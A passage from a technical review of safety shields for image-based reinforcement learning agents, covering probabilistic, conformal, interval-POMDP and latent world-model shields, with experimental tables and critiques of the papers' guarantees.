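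Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the base policy. If $p$ is the safety of an action drawn from the base policy, the expected safety is $\mathbb{E}[p]$ before shielding and $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$ afterwards. Shielding can't lower it, because the mean of the squares is never less than the square of the mean. In the lava example, safety rises from 0.355 to 0.78. The proof covers only a single step, and it uses the program's own values of $p$, so it guarantees nothing about the real lava if those values are wrong. Because the formula can shift every probability slightly, counting blocked actions no longer measures how much the shield intervenes, a problem discussed in a later section.

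### Image experiments with probabilistic shields

Yang and colleagues trained agents on small greyscale images in three environments: Stars (collect stars and avoid stationary fires on a 15 × 15 grid), Pacman (the same, but the fires move) and Car Racing (stay off the grass). Each had an easier and a harder version. The recognisers were convolutional networks trained beforehand on 2,000 or 3,000 labelled images. They reached more than 99% accuracy on 100 test images and stayed fixed during reinforcement learning.

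The full method, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), trains the policy through the shield and adds a loss of $-\alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, which penalises the network when the shielded policy still looks unsafe. Yang and colleagues compared PLPG with plain PPO and with a hard shield modelled on Hunt and colleagues' shield. The hard shield used the same rules as PLPG but rounded the recogniser's output to 0 or 1. The table gives the number of violations during 600,000 training steps, averaged over five seeds and scaled separately for each row. "Exact" means the shield received the true facts, and "recognised" means it relied on the recognition networks.

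| Environment | PPO | Hard shield, exact | Hard shield, recognised | PLPG, exact | PLPG, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

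PLPG had the fewest violations in most cases, and its returns were similar to or slightly higher than the other agents'. But many violations remained. In Pacman 1, a value of 0.65 corresponds to about 4,500 violations.

The hard shield did about as badly with exact facts, which need no rounding, as with recognised ones (averages of 0.58 and 0.55 over the six rows), which gives little support to Yang and colleagues' conclusion that rounding the recogniser's output harms safety. With exact facts and rules that contain no probabilities, the formula for $\pi^+$ reduces to an ordinary mask, so most of PLPG's advantage probably comes from how it trains the policy. The facts were also incomplete. In Car Racing, they included whether there was grass ahead, to the left or to the right, but not how fast the car was sliding, and the hard shield with exact facts caused more violations than no shield.

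In some environments, much of the reduction in violations came from the extra loss. In Stars 1 with recognised facts, reweighting without the loss ($\alpha = 0$) gave a violation score of 0.29, compared with 0.01 for the full method and 0.00 for the hard shield. Yang and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ in each environment and chose the one with the fewest violations. The hard shield had no such setting to tune, so the comparison favours PLPG somewhat.

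In Pacman, extending the program to look three steps ahead instead of one lowered violations from 0.82 to 0.57, but raised the time for one evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by training a safety critic to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe. On the larger of two maps, learning the critic during training reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same manoeuvres. The agent received its coordinates and error-free sensor readings, so the result doesn't yet extend to images.

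### Learning the symbols during training

Both designs need labelled images to train a recogniser before reinforcement learning starts, even if a program can generate those images. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the recogniser and the policy together, without labels for individual objects.

Their image task is Visual Sudoku, in which the agent fills a board one cell at a time and sees the board as a picture of handwritten digits. The designer supplies a list of propositions ("the top-left cell contains a 1"), a constraint on which of them can be true together (a cell can't contain both a 1 and a 2), and a precondition for every action (a number can go in a cell only if it appears nowhere else in that row or column). The method, called NSAM, then works as follows:

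1. Before training, a program compiles the constraint into a circuit that gives zero probability to every impossible combination of propositions.
2. At each step, a neural network reads the image and sets the remaining probabilities in the circuit.
3. The shield takes the most probable description of the board, masks every action whose precondition is false under that description, and rescales the rest.
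4. After the move, the learner receives a single label $y$, which is 1 if the boards before and after the move both obeyed the constraint and 0 otherwise.
5. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm adjusts the network so that the estimated probability of each action's precondition matches the labels.

A 5 × 5 board has 125 propositions, so one bit per move is far less supervision than a full description. Han and colleagues suggest getting that bit from labelled data or an automatic detector of violations. In a simulator, the detector can read the true state. A robot would need another way to detect violations, and would have to commit some to learn from them. NSAM learns only what the image contains, and the designer writes down what is forbidden.

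Han and colleagues tested NSAM on 16 tasks with five runs each. Only the four Visual Sudoku tasks used images. The table shows the percentage of training episodes with at least one forbidden move.

| Board | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | KCAC | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 × 3 | 99.6 | 100 | 40.3 | 34.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 100 | 100 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 0.6 |
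| 5 × 5 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 | 53.7 | 2.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian trains against a cost constraint like those described in the first section, and KCAC, an earlier method, uses knowledge of the constraints to reduce invalid actions. Two other baselines, Rainbow and RC-PPO, broke the rules in more than 60% of episodes on every board. NSAM also earned the highest reward on the three larger boards and tied with PPO on the smallest. PPO has no access to the rules, so comparing NSAM with KCAC and PLPG is more informative.

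The preconditions help because the agent can apply what it learns from one mistake to other moves. When Han and colleagues trained on a single forbidden move, PPO-Lagrangian lowered the probability of that move only, while NSAM lowered the probabilities of four. Performance became highly unstable when they replaced the circuit with an ordinary network. However, the mask is unreliable at first, and violations were more frequent early in training. Those violations are harmless in a puzzle, but they mean that NSAM lacks the protection a shield provides from the start of training.

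### Wrong symbols that satisfy the rule

NSAM's network learns from whether moves were allowed, so a low violation rate doesn't prove that its symbols are correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model makes accurate predictions that comply with the rules although its symbols don't mean what their names suggest.

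In the main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a network learns both concepts from correct decisions to stop or go. It can confuse the two without making a wrong decision, because either one means "stop". The confusion becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts under another rule, such as one that lets an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when there are people in the road.

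The smallest Sudoku board permits a similar shortcut. On a 2 × 2 board, the top-right and bottom-left cells each share a row or column with both of the other cells. Given the preconditions that Han and colleagues state, a network that swapped the contents of these two cells in its description would produce the same masks as a correct one. If a designer then changed the rule to apply to rows only, the masks would be wrong. On a 3 × 3 board, swapping the top-middle and middle-left cells would already cause errors during training, because the top-right cell shares a row with the top-middle cell but no row or column with the middle-left one.

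More data of the same kind may not help. In the driving example, the shortcut remains possible even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct network and the one using the shortcut make the same decisions on all of them. Marconato and colleagues also stress that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture alone won't remove the problem. Whether a shortcut is possible depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the mappings the network can learn and the loss.

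The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, as Hunt and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did when they trained their recognisers. Yang and colleagues also kept the recognisers fixed afterwards, which matters because otherwise training could have lowered the safety loss by making the recogniser detect no fire anywhere.

Without concept labels, designers can train on several tasks whose rules use the same concepts differently. For instance, training on both the ambulance rule and the ordinary one would penalise a network that confused pedestrians with red lights. Other options in the survey include editing the rules, requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols, and using ensembles to help detect a model's shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that such strategies can greatly reduce shortcuts and sometimes eliminate them, but they consider finding effective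 ones that need little annotation an open problem.

Outside a simulator, someone has to supply the concept labels. Even a recogniser with the right concepts will sometimes miss an object, so the guarantee for the whole shield depends on statistical bounds on how often it misses one.

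## Safety guarantees when image recognition makes mistakes

A shield can account for recognition errors by using a set of possible states instead of the recogniser's single best guess, and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. A large set rarely excludes the true state, but it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

### Every state the observations allow

The shield that Carr and colleagues combined with deep reinforcement learning uses the most cautious set, the belief support. It contains every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write the update after action $a$ and observation $z$ as

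$$B' = \{s' : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0\}.$$

A state enters the new set $B'$ if the action could lead there from some state in the old set $B$ and the observation could occur there. The designer needs to know which events are possible, but not how probable they are. The shield allows an action only if every support $B'$ that could follow is winning, meaning some policy can still keep the agent safe. As with the classical shield, the guarantee holds as long as the model includes everything that can happen.

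A neural network recogniser can make almost any error. Suppose the floor of the lava room is sticky, so a forward move leaves the agent where it is one time in ten. The agent starts at (2, 1) and tries to move south three times, towards the row with the gap. The recogniser then outputs "row 4". It outputs the correct row 98% of the time and each of the five wrong rows 0.4% of the time.

After three moves the agent could be in any of rows 1 to 4, and the report eliminates none of them, because the recogniser could produce it in every row. Driving east is safe only in row 4, so the shield forbids it. More moves and more reports don't help, since neither can ever shrink the support to row 4 alone. Yet the agent is almost certainly in front of the gap. The probability of row 4 is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ before the report, and afterwards it is

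$$\frac{0.729 \times 0.98}{0.729 \times 0.98 + 0.271 \times 0.004} \approx 0.998.$$

This agent can turn on the spot, but a vehicle that can't stop may have all its actions blocked. An aeroplane at the far left of a taxiway and pointing left has to steer right, and one at the far right and pointing right has to steer left. If the support contains both states, the shield blocks left, right and straight ahead. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that shields for rules that only require avoidance may block all actions. Their rules also require the agent to be able to reach a goal, which keeps it out of dead ends, but this only works if a winning support exists.

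Shields are also hard to compute for large models, because a model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, or 65,535 for only 16 states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu split the model into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and compute a shield for each. They report shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. However, splitting the model doesn't make the shield any less cautious for a given support.

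### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a smaller set, at the price of a chosen probability $\alpha$ that the true state is missing from it. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, according to Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It works with any recogniser that assigns a probability $p(s \mid o)$ to each state $s$ given an image $o$:

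1. Collect $n$ images that played no part in training, each with its true state. These are the calibration pairs $(o_i, s_i)$.
2. Give each pair a score that is high when the recogniser did badly. A common choice is $1 - p(s_i \mid o_i)$.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new image, keep every state that would score at most $q$: $C(o) = \{s : 1 - p(s \mid o) \le q\}$.

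The resulting guarantee is

$$\Pr[s \in C(o)] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration pairs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.9, the set contains every state that the recogniser assigns a probability of at least 0.1. A clear image with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 produces a set of one state, while a blurred image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produces a set of three.

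The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new pair comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties), so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 0.95. This guarantee holds even if the recogniser is poor or badly overconfident, though the sets will be larger. Formally, the pairs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new pairs together wouldn't change their joint probability.

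The guarantee is an average over all images, so coverage can be much lower on some kinds of images. Suppose 8% of images come from the edge of a taxiway, where mistakes are most dangerous. If coverage is 49% on those images and 99% on the rest, the average is still 95%, but the set misses the true state about half the time at the edge. Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for each individual input when the data may follow an arbitrary continuous distribution.

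### The conformal shield

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, put these sets in front of an ordinary shield. They first compute the shield $\nabla(s)$ for an agent with perfect recognition. It allows every action whose $risk(s,a)$, the measure from the first section, is at most $\delta$, counting only violations within a fixed number of steps. At run time, the conformal shield allows the actions that pass in every state of the set:

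$$\hat\nabla(o) = \bigcap_{s \in C(o)} \nabla(s).$$

Nobody has to model how the world produces images, which the belief-support approach requires at least in outline. The local guarantee they aim for is that, for an allowed action $a$ in the true state $s$,

$$\Pr[risk(s,a) \le \delta] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the action leaves at least one policy available that keeps the risk over the next few steps within $\delta$, assuming perfect recognition from then on. This follows if coverage holds, because an action allowed for every state in the set is allowed for the true state whenever the set contains it.

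But Scarbro and colleagues don't prove that coverage holds for the shielded agent. They write that they "would like to guarantee" the local property, and explain that the calibration images come from an unshielded agent that picks actions at random. In the abstract, they are less careful and describe the construction as providing run-time safety guarantees. They leave a proof of the local property and any guarantee for a whole run to future work.

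The paper's only theorem about whole runs assumes perfect recognition. If the agent starts safe and never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action, the probability of a violation within $T$ steps is at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 30 steps, the bound is 96%. The paper also gives an example that reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter general bound exists under the same assumptions.

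### Taxiing with a conformal shield

In their experiments, Scarbro and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in place of an aeroplane on a simulated taxiway. They placed it at random, took 5,500 camera images and used 825 of them (15%) for calibration. The recogniser sorted each image into one of 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings. The agent could go straight, left or right, and each command had a 10% chance of changing into one of the other two.

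The experiments compared coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.3, over runs of up to 30 steps. A model checker calculated the outcomes from a table of how often the recogniser produced each set in each state, so no robot drove these runs. The baseline applied the shield designed for perfect recognition to the recogniser's best guess.

The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. At 95% coverage, it also completed more runs than the baseline. At the two higher levels, it completed fewer, because the prediction sets grew so large that the agent was very likely to get stuck, with no action that was safe for every possibility in the set. Some of the reduction in accidents at high coverage therefore came from runs that ended early. Scarbro and colleagues count getting stuck as the end of a run and do not specify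 what a real aeroplane should do next. Halting or calling an operator would be reasonable on a taxiway but not much use in flight.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

The conformal shield treats each image separately and gives every state in the set equal weight, however unlikely it is. In the sticky lava room, the agent's movements made row 4 likely before the recogniser had reported anything. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that uses this history and the probability of each state, and allows for uncertainty in the recogniser's estimated error rates.

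One method is to count how often the recogniser gives each output in each true state, then turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that is valid for any sample size. If an error never occurs in 100 images, for example, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. The model that uses these ranges instead of exact observation probabilities is called an interval POMDP.

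In the lava room, suppose the engineer collects 100 images from each of the six rows. The recogniser reports "row 4" for 97 of the images from row 4 and for none of the others. There are 36 combinations of true and reported row. To be 95% confident in all 36 intervals at once, the engineer can let each one fail with a probability of at most 0.05/36, which makes them wider. The report "row 4" then has a probability of at least 87% in row 4 and at most 7% in any other row. In the worst case, the probability that the agent is in row 4 after three moves and the report is

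$$\frac{0.729 \times 0.87}{0.729 \times 0.87 + 0.271 \times 0.07} \approx 0.97.$$

The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability that it is safe reaches a threshold $\beta$. It lets the agent drive through the gap when $\beta = 0.95$ but not when $\beta = 0.99$.

The next step starts from a range of beliefs (probability distributions over states) instead of a single one. The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, since its number of corners can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep an upper and a lower bound for each state's probability and update them by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. These bounds include every possible belief and some impossible ones, so the simplification can block a safe action but never allows a forbidden one.

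The guarantee has two layers. With a chosen confidence over the random draw of labelled images, all the intervals contain the true rates. If they do, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(\beta\eta)^H,$$

where $\eta$ is the lowest probability that an action the ordinary shield allows in a safe state leads to another safe state. In all four of their test environments $\eta = 1$, so the bound is $\beta^H$.

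### Results against the belief-support shield

Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 episodes for each setting, with recognition error rates drawn at random from within the intervals. In each episode, the agent failed, got stuck with no allowed action, or reached the end safely. They tried nine values of $\beta$, and the table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome for the value with the fewest failures. Their simpler variant, the single-belief shield, tracks one belief from the estimated error rates and ignores the uncertainty in them.

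| Environment | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (16 states) | Interval | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 |
| | Single-belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 |
| | Belief-support | 9 | 91 | 0 |
| Obstacle grid (50 states) | Interval | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 |
| | Single-belief | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 |
| | Belief-support | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Pole balancing (82 states) | Single-belief | 1.5 | 0 | 98.5 |
| | Belief-support | 1.5 | 0 | 98.5 |

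In the taxiing task, no winning support exists, so the belief-support shield blocked almost every run from the first step. The obstacle grid has only three observations for its 50 states, and the belief-support shield was nearly as useless there. In pole balancing, one observation almost identifies the state, and the belief-support shield did as well as the single-belief shield.

A belief-support shield should never fail if its model is correct. Scarbro and Mangal's shield probably failed a few times because they computed it from estimated error rates. In such a model, an error that never occurred in the data is impossible, but it can still happen during a run.

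The evidence that the interval shield is better than the single-belief shield is weaker. At its best setting for safe completions, the single-belief shield completed 63% of taxiing runs, compared with 53% for the interval shield. In a second set of taxiing runs, with error rates chosen to cause failures, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield, but the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with 0.5% for the single-belief shield. The interval shield was too slow for pole balancing and for a larger environment with 344 states. Even in the taxiing task, it took about 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield.

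Scarbro and Mangal also tested the 2025 conformal shield on that shield's own recognition data. At 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95% coverage, none got stuck, but 75% failed within 20 steps. With the interval shield, 32% of runs failed and 46% got stuck on the same data. None of the shields looks ready for use on an aeroplane. The controller in these comparisons learned from the recogniser's outputs rather than from pixels, so the results are better evidence about the shields than about agents that learn from images.

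### From one step to a whole episode

A coverage of 95% sounds high until it has to hold a hundred times in a row. The union bound is the simplest way to get from steps to episodes. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so over $T$ steps

$$\Pr[\text{at least one miss}] \le T\alpha,$$

whether or not the misses are related. For 100 steps at 95% coverage the bound is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which says nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. At 99.9% it is 0.1.

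| Coverage per step | Bound on any miss in 100 steps | Same, if misses are independent | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | No information | 99.4% | 19 |
| 99% | No information | 63% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 9.5% | 999 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 1% | 9,999 |

The last column follows from the formula for $k$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th score, and the set has to include every state. The taxiing experiment used 825 calibration images, fewer than the 999 needed for 99.9%. With exactly 999, the threshold is the single worst score, so one mislabelled or badly lit image can make every set very large.

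Successive video frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster. At 95% coverage, there are five misses per 100 steps on average. These could be concentrated in as few as 5% of episodes or spread evenly so that every episode contains at least one, and the guarantee allows both cases. Clustering leaves more episodes free of misses, but if the recogniser misses the lava for 20 frames in a row, the shield can't use the next frame to correct the error.

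When image recognition misses the true state, the agent may still avoid an accident, because the actions allowed for the wrong states may also be safe in the true one. Even perfect recognition would leave the risk $\delta$ that the shield accepts at each step.

The interval shield's guarantee covers whole episodes, but it shrinks just as quickly with episode length. For 20 taxiing steps with $\beta = 0.95$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while 66% of the test runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing 90% over 100 steps would require a $\beta$ of about 0.999. The agent in the sticky lava room could then no longer enter the gap after a single report, because its worst-case probability is only 97%.

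Engineers can avoid adding up the error probabilities of individual steps by calibrating on whole episodes. Each episode's score is its worst score at any step, and 99 calibration episodes are enough to guarantee that the sets contain the true state at every step in 99% of new episodes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly scores whole trajectories. Clusters of errors no longer matter, but the threshold now depends on the worst step of each episode, so the sets get larger and the agent gets stuck more often.

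### Calibration images from a different agent

All the conformal guarantees above assume that the agent sees images like those in the calibration set. This is usually false in reinforcement learning. Suppose the conformal set misses the true state in 1% of images taken far from lava and 20% of those taken beside it. An agent that moves at random spends 20% of its time beside the lava, so its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, which is within the 5% that a 95% guarantee allows. The trained agent takes the shortest route and spends 70% of its time beside the lava, so its miss rate is 14.3% with the same recogniser in the same room.

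The shield also contributes to the problem. Engineers calibrate the recogniser on images from one policy, but using the calibrated recogniser changes what the robot does and therefore what it sees. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift. Collecting new images after each change helps, and Scarbro and colleagues suggest doing so repeatedly, but each new threshold changes the robot's behaviour again. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its data, and adds an offset to cover the next policy. This requires a bound on how much a policy change can shift the scores.

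Another approach gives more weight to calibration images that the new policy is likely to encounter. The weights are ratios of probabilities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. This is a serious obstacle to using the approach with images.

Engineers can instead assume a limit on the total shift. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust version that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. In the lava example, the share of time beside the lava rises from 20% to 70%, which is a distance of 0.5 in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event). A bound that covers every shift of this size must allow the miss rate to rise by up to 50 percentage points, although it actually rose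 by less than ten. Online methods adjust the threshold as errors appear, but as *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes, they guarantee coverage only in the long run, not at each step. Long-run coverage does not protect an agent that dies on its first serious mistake.

*Perceive With Confidence* leaves the robot's policy out of the calculation by giving each calibration environment a single score, based on the worst detection error from any position in it. The guarantee then applies wherever the robot goes in a new environment, as long as that environment resembles the calibration ones. The method needs many calibration environments, and bounding boxes large enough for the worst viewpoint in each.

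The interval shield gets a similar benefit from estimating error rates separately for each state. A trained agent may visit the cells beside the lava more often, but this alone doesn't change how often the recogniser errs in any one of them. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish this kind of shift from a change in the error rates, such as one caused by different lighting. Their intervals cover such a change only if the new rates still fall within them.

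When states are coarse, the recogniser's error rates can depend on the agent's behaviour. One of the 15 taxiing states covers a band of positions and angles. If the trained agent keeps to the edge of that band, where the recogniser confuses it with the next one, the error rate for that state rises. The calculation also assumes that reports are independent given the state. If a shadow makes row 3 look like row 4, ten frames of the same shadow produce ten wrong reports, and the shield's estimated probability of row 4 approaches 1.

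## Shields that look ahead in a learned world model

The shields described so far get their model of what actions do from an engineer or a simulator, but a shield can also learn one from the agent's experience. As the agent acts, it stores each image, each action and a label for whether the step broke the safety rule. A neural network learns from this record to predict what follows from an action, and the shield runs the network forward from the current image to look for violations. Training still requires a way to detect violations, which the simulator provides in the experiments below, but the trained shield needs only images.

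### The recurrent state-space model

The shields in this section that work from images all build on Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state has two parts. The vector $h_t$ is a memory of everything up to now, and $z_t$ is a random sample that represents what the memory alone can't determine. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) used 200 numbers for $h_t$ and 30 for $z_t$, with images of 12,288 numbers each, the same size as the lava room's.

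Three networks update the latent state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The network $f$ updates the memory after each action. The encoder $q$ combines the memory with the new image $o_t$, and the predictor $p$ predicts the result without the image. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs of $q$ and $p$. Once the predictor is good, the model can generate an imagined future without images by feeding each prediction $\hat z_t$ into the next memory update.

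Other networks, called heads, take the latent state as input. One is trained to reconstruct the image, and this training encourages the latent state to retain the image's content. Another predicts the reward. A further head, added by He and colleagues, classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe and is trained on the violation labels.

In the lava room, the encoder turns the picture of the agent at (2, 2), facing east, into a latent state of 230 numbers, none of which stands for lava. The model then predicts the result of a forward move, and the violation head classifies that result. The head can detect the danger only because earlier steps into orange cells were labelled "unsafe".

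### Latent shielding

He and colleagues call their method latent shielding. At each step it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the current latent state from the image and the memory.
2. The shield generates $N$ imagined futures of $H$ steps. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the base policy's own choices, plus some random noise.
3. The violation head classifies every state in every future.
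4. If the share of futures that contain an unsafe state is above a threshold, the shield rejects the action. It then tries the other actions until one passes, and picks a random action if none does.

He and colleagues started from the emulator-based shield of Giacobbe and colleagues, which may have to try every sequence of actions. Latent shielding samples only futures the agent is likely to follow, so it can look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

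In their image environment, He and colleagues used 20 simulated futures of two steps each and lowered the threshold for rejecting an action from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. By the end, three unsafe futures out of 20 were enough. Suppose the model gives a forward move a 30% chance of ending in lava. The shield would block that move about 96% of the time. A move with a 10% chance is under the threshold, but the shield would still block it about 32% of the time, because 20 samples give only a rough estimate.

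### Punishment and a delayed start

Whenever the shield overrides an action or a real violation occurs, He and colleagues replace the environment's reward for that step with a fixed penalty. The base policy then learns to stop proposing such actions, so the shield intervenes less. The penalty also applies when the shield wrongly overrides a safe action, so the agent can learn to avoid safe actions if the shield is inaccurate. The published pseudocode stores the proposed action with each step, even when the next image results from the shield's replacement action. If the actual code does the same, the world model learns the wrong consequences for rejected actions.

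He and colleagues also keep the shield off at first. The violation head starts with random weights, and if it classifies every state as unsafe, the shield will block the exploration that could correct it. In the image environment, the first ten episodes ran without the shield, five of them with random actions. The shield was then active in every third episode until episode 20, in every second episode until episode 30, and in every episode after that. On a fixed grid, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start. He and colleagues compared only reward, so it is unknown how many extra violations the delay caused.

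The head has to learn about lava from steps into lava, whatever the schedule. He et al. accept that the agent must visit unsafe states during training unless pre-training is possible. A robot would have to have accidents to produce the shield's training data.

### Results on Visual Grid World

In Visual Grid World, the agent sees the whole grid as an image and has to reach black targets without entering red cells. He and colleagues used a fixed grid and a version that generates a new grid for each episode. They trained five agents per method, each with a different seed. The simulator shield in the table is by Giacobbe and colleagues.

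| Grid | Measure | Unshielded | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| | Training violations | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| | Test reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Generated | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| | Training violations | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| | Test reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |

After training, latent shielding reduced violations by a factor of about 7.5 on both kinds of grid. During training on generated grids, it reduced them by only 8%, or 1,291 violations, which could easily be chance because the standard deviation among the unshielded agents was 4,686. On the fixed grid, it reduced training violations by 45%, probably because the model could learn where the red cells were instead of having to recognise them in new places.

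The shielded agents had both a shield and an extra punishment, and the unshielded agents had neither. He et al. did not test the punishment alone, so some of the improvement at test time may come from a better base policy rather than the shield.

The agents with the simulator shield never entered a red cell, but their world models predicted images less accurately. He and colleagues suggest that these agents had trouble representing unsafe states because they had never been in one. A learned shield that worked perfectly from the start would have the same problem, because it would keep the agent from collecting examples of unsafe states.

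A second environment, in which a car must stop short of a cliff, gives the agent its speed and distance as two numbers, so it provides no evidence about learning from pixels.

### Safety critics and a learned safe policy

Two steps of look-ahead are enough when the hazards are fixed cells, but would not be enough in the ice corridor described earlier, where the agent's only mistake happens seven steps before it reaches the lava. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably solve this, because the model predicts each step from its previous prediction, so errors build up.

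Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the imagined futures at 15 steps and use a safety critic to estimate what happens afterwards. They replace the yes-or-no violation head with a cost head, which learns to predict a cost of $C$ for a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates the expected discounted cost from a latent state $s$ if the base policy stays in control:

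$$V^C(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The calculation treats a violation as the end of the episode, so the value should never exceed $C$. In the ice corridor, the critic could learn that every icy cell has a value near $C$, but only if the training data include slides that ended in lava. The shield would then reject the first step onto the ice even if the lava were beyond the last imagined state.

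The method trains two critics and uses the lower of their two cost estimates, because critics tend to overestimate costs, which would make the shield too conservative. The drawback is that the shield relies on the more optimistic critic whenever the two disagree.

When the shield rejects an action, latent shielding searches for any other action that passes the check. Approximate model-based shielding instead trains a second policy, the safe policy, to minimise expected cost and ignore reward, and uses its action as the fallback. The safe policy learns in the same world model, so early in training it is no more reliable than the shield.

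The shield adds up the predicted costs of each imagined future and counts the future as safe if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t + \min\{V^C_1(s_H), V^C_2(s_H)\} < \gamma^{T-1} C.$$

Here the imagined future is $H = 15$ steps long, while the shield is supposed to check $T = 30$ steps ahead. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, equates 30 steps with two seconds of play and uses a discount of $\gamma = 0.999$, which puts the limit at about $0.97C$.

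This limit makes sense for a single violation that either happens or doesn't, but a critic's estimate is an average. Suppose all the imagined futures are free of violations for 15 steps and end in states from which the agent has a 50% chance of hitting lava on the next step. An accurate critic would return $0.5C$ for each, which is below $0.97C$, so every future would count as safe. The critic therefore reliably extends the look-ahead only for hazards that are almost certain.

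### Counting 512 imagined futures

The shield generates $m = 512$ imagined futures at each step and lets the proposed action through if the share of safe ones is at least

$$1 - \Delta + \epsilon = 1 - 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99.$$

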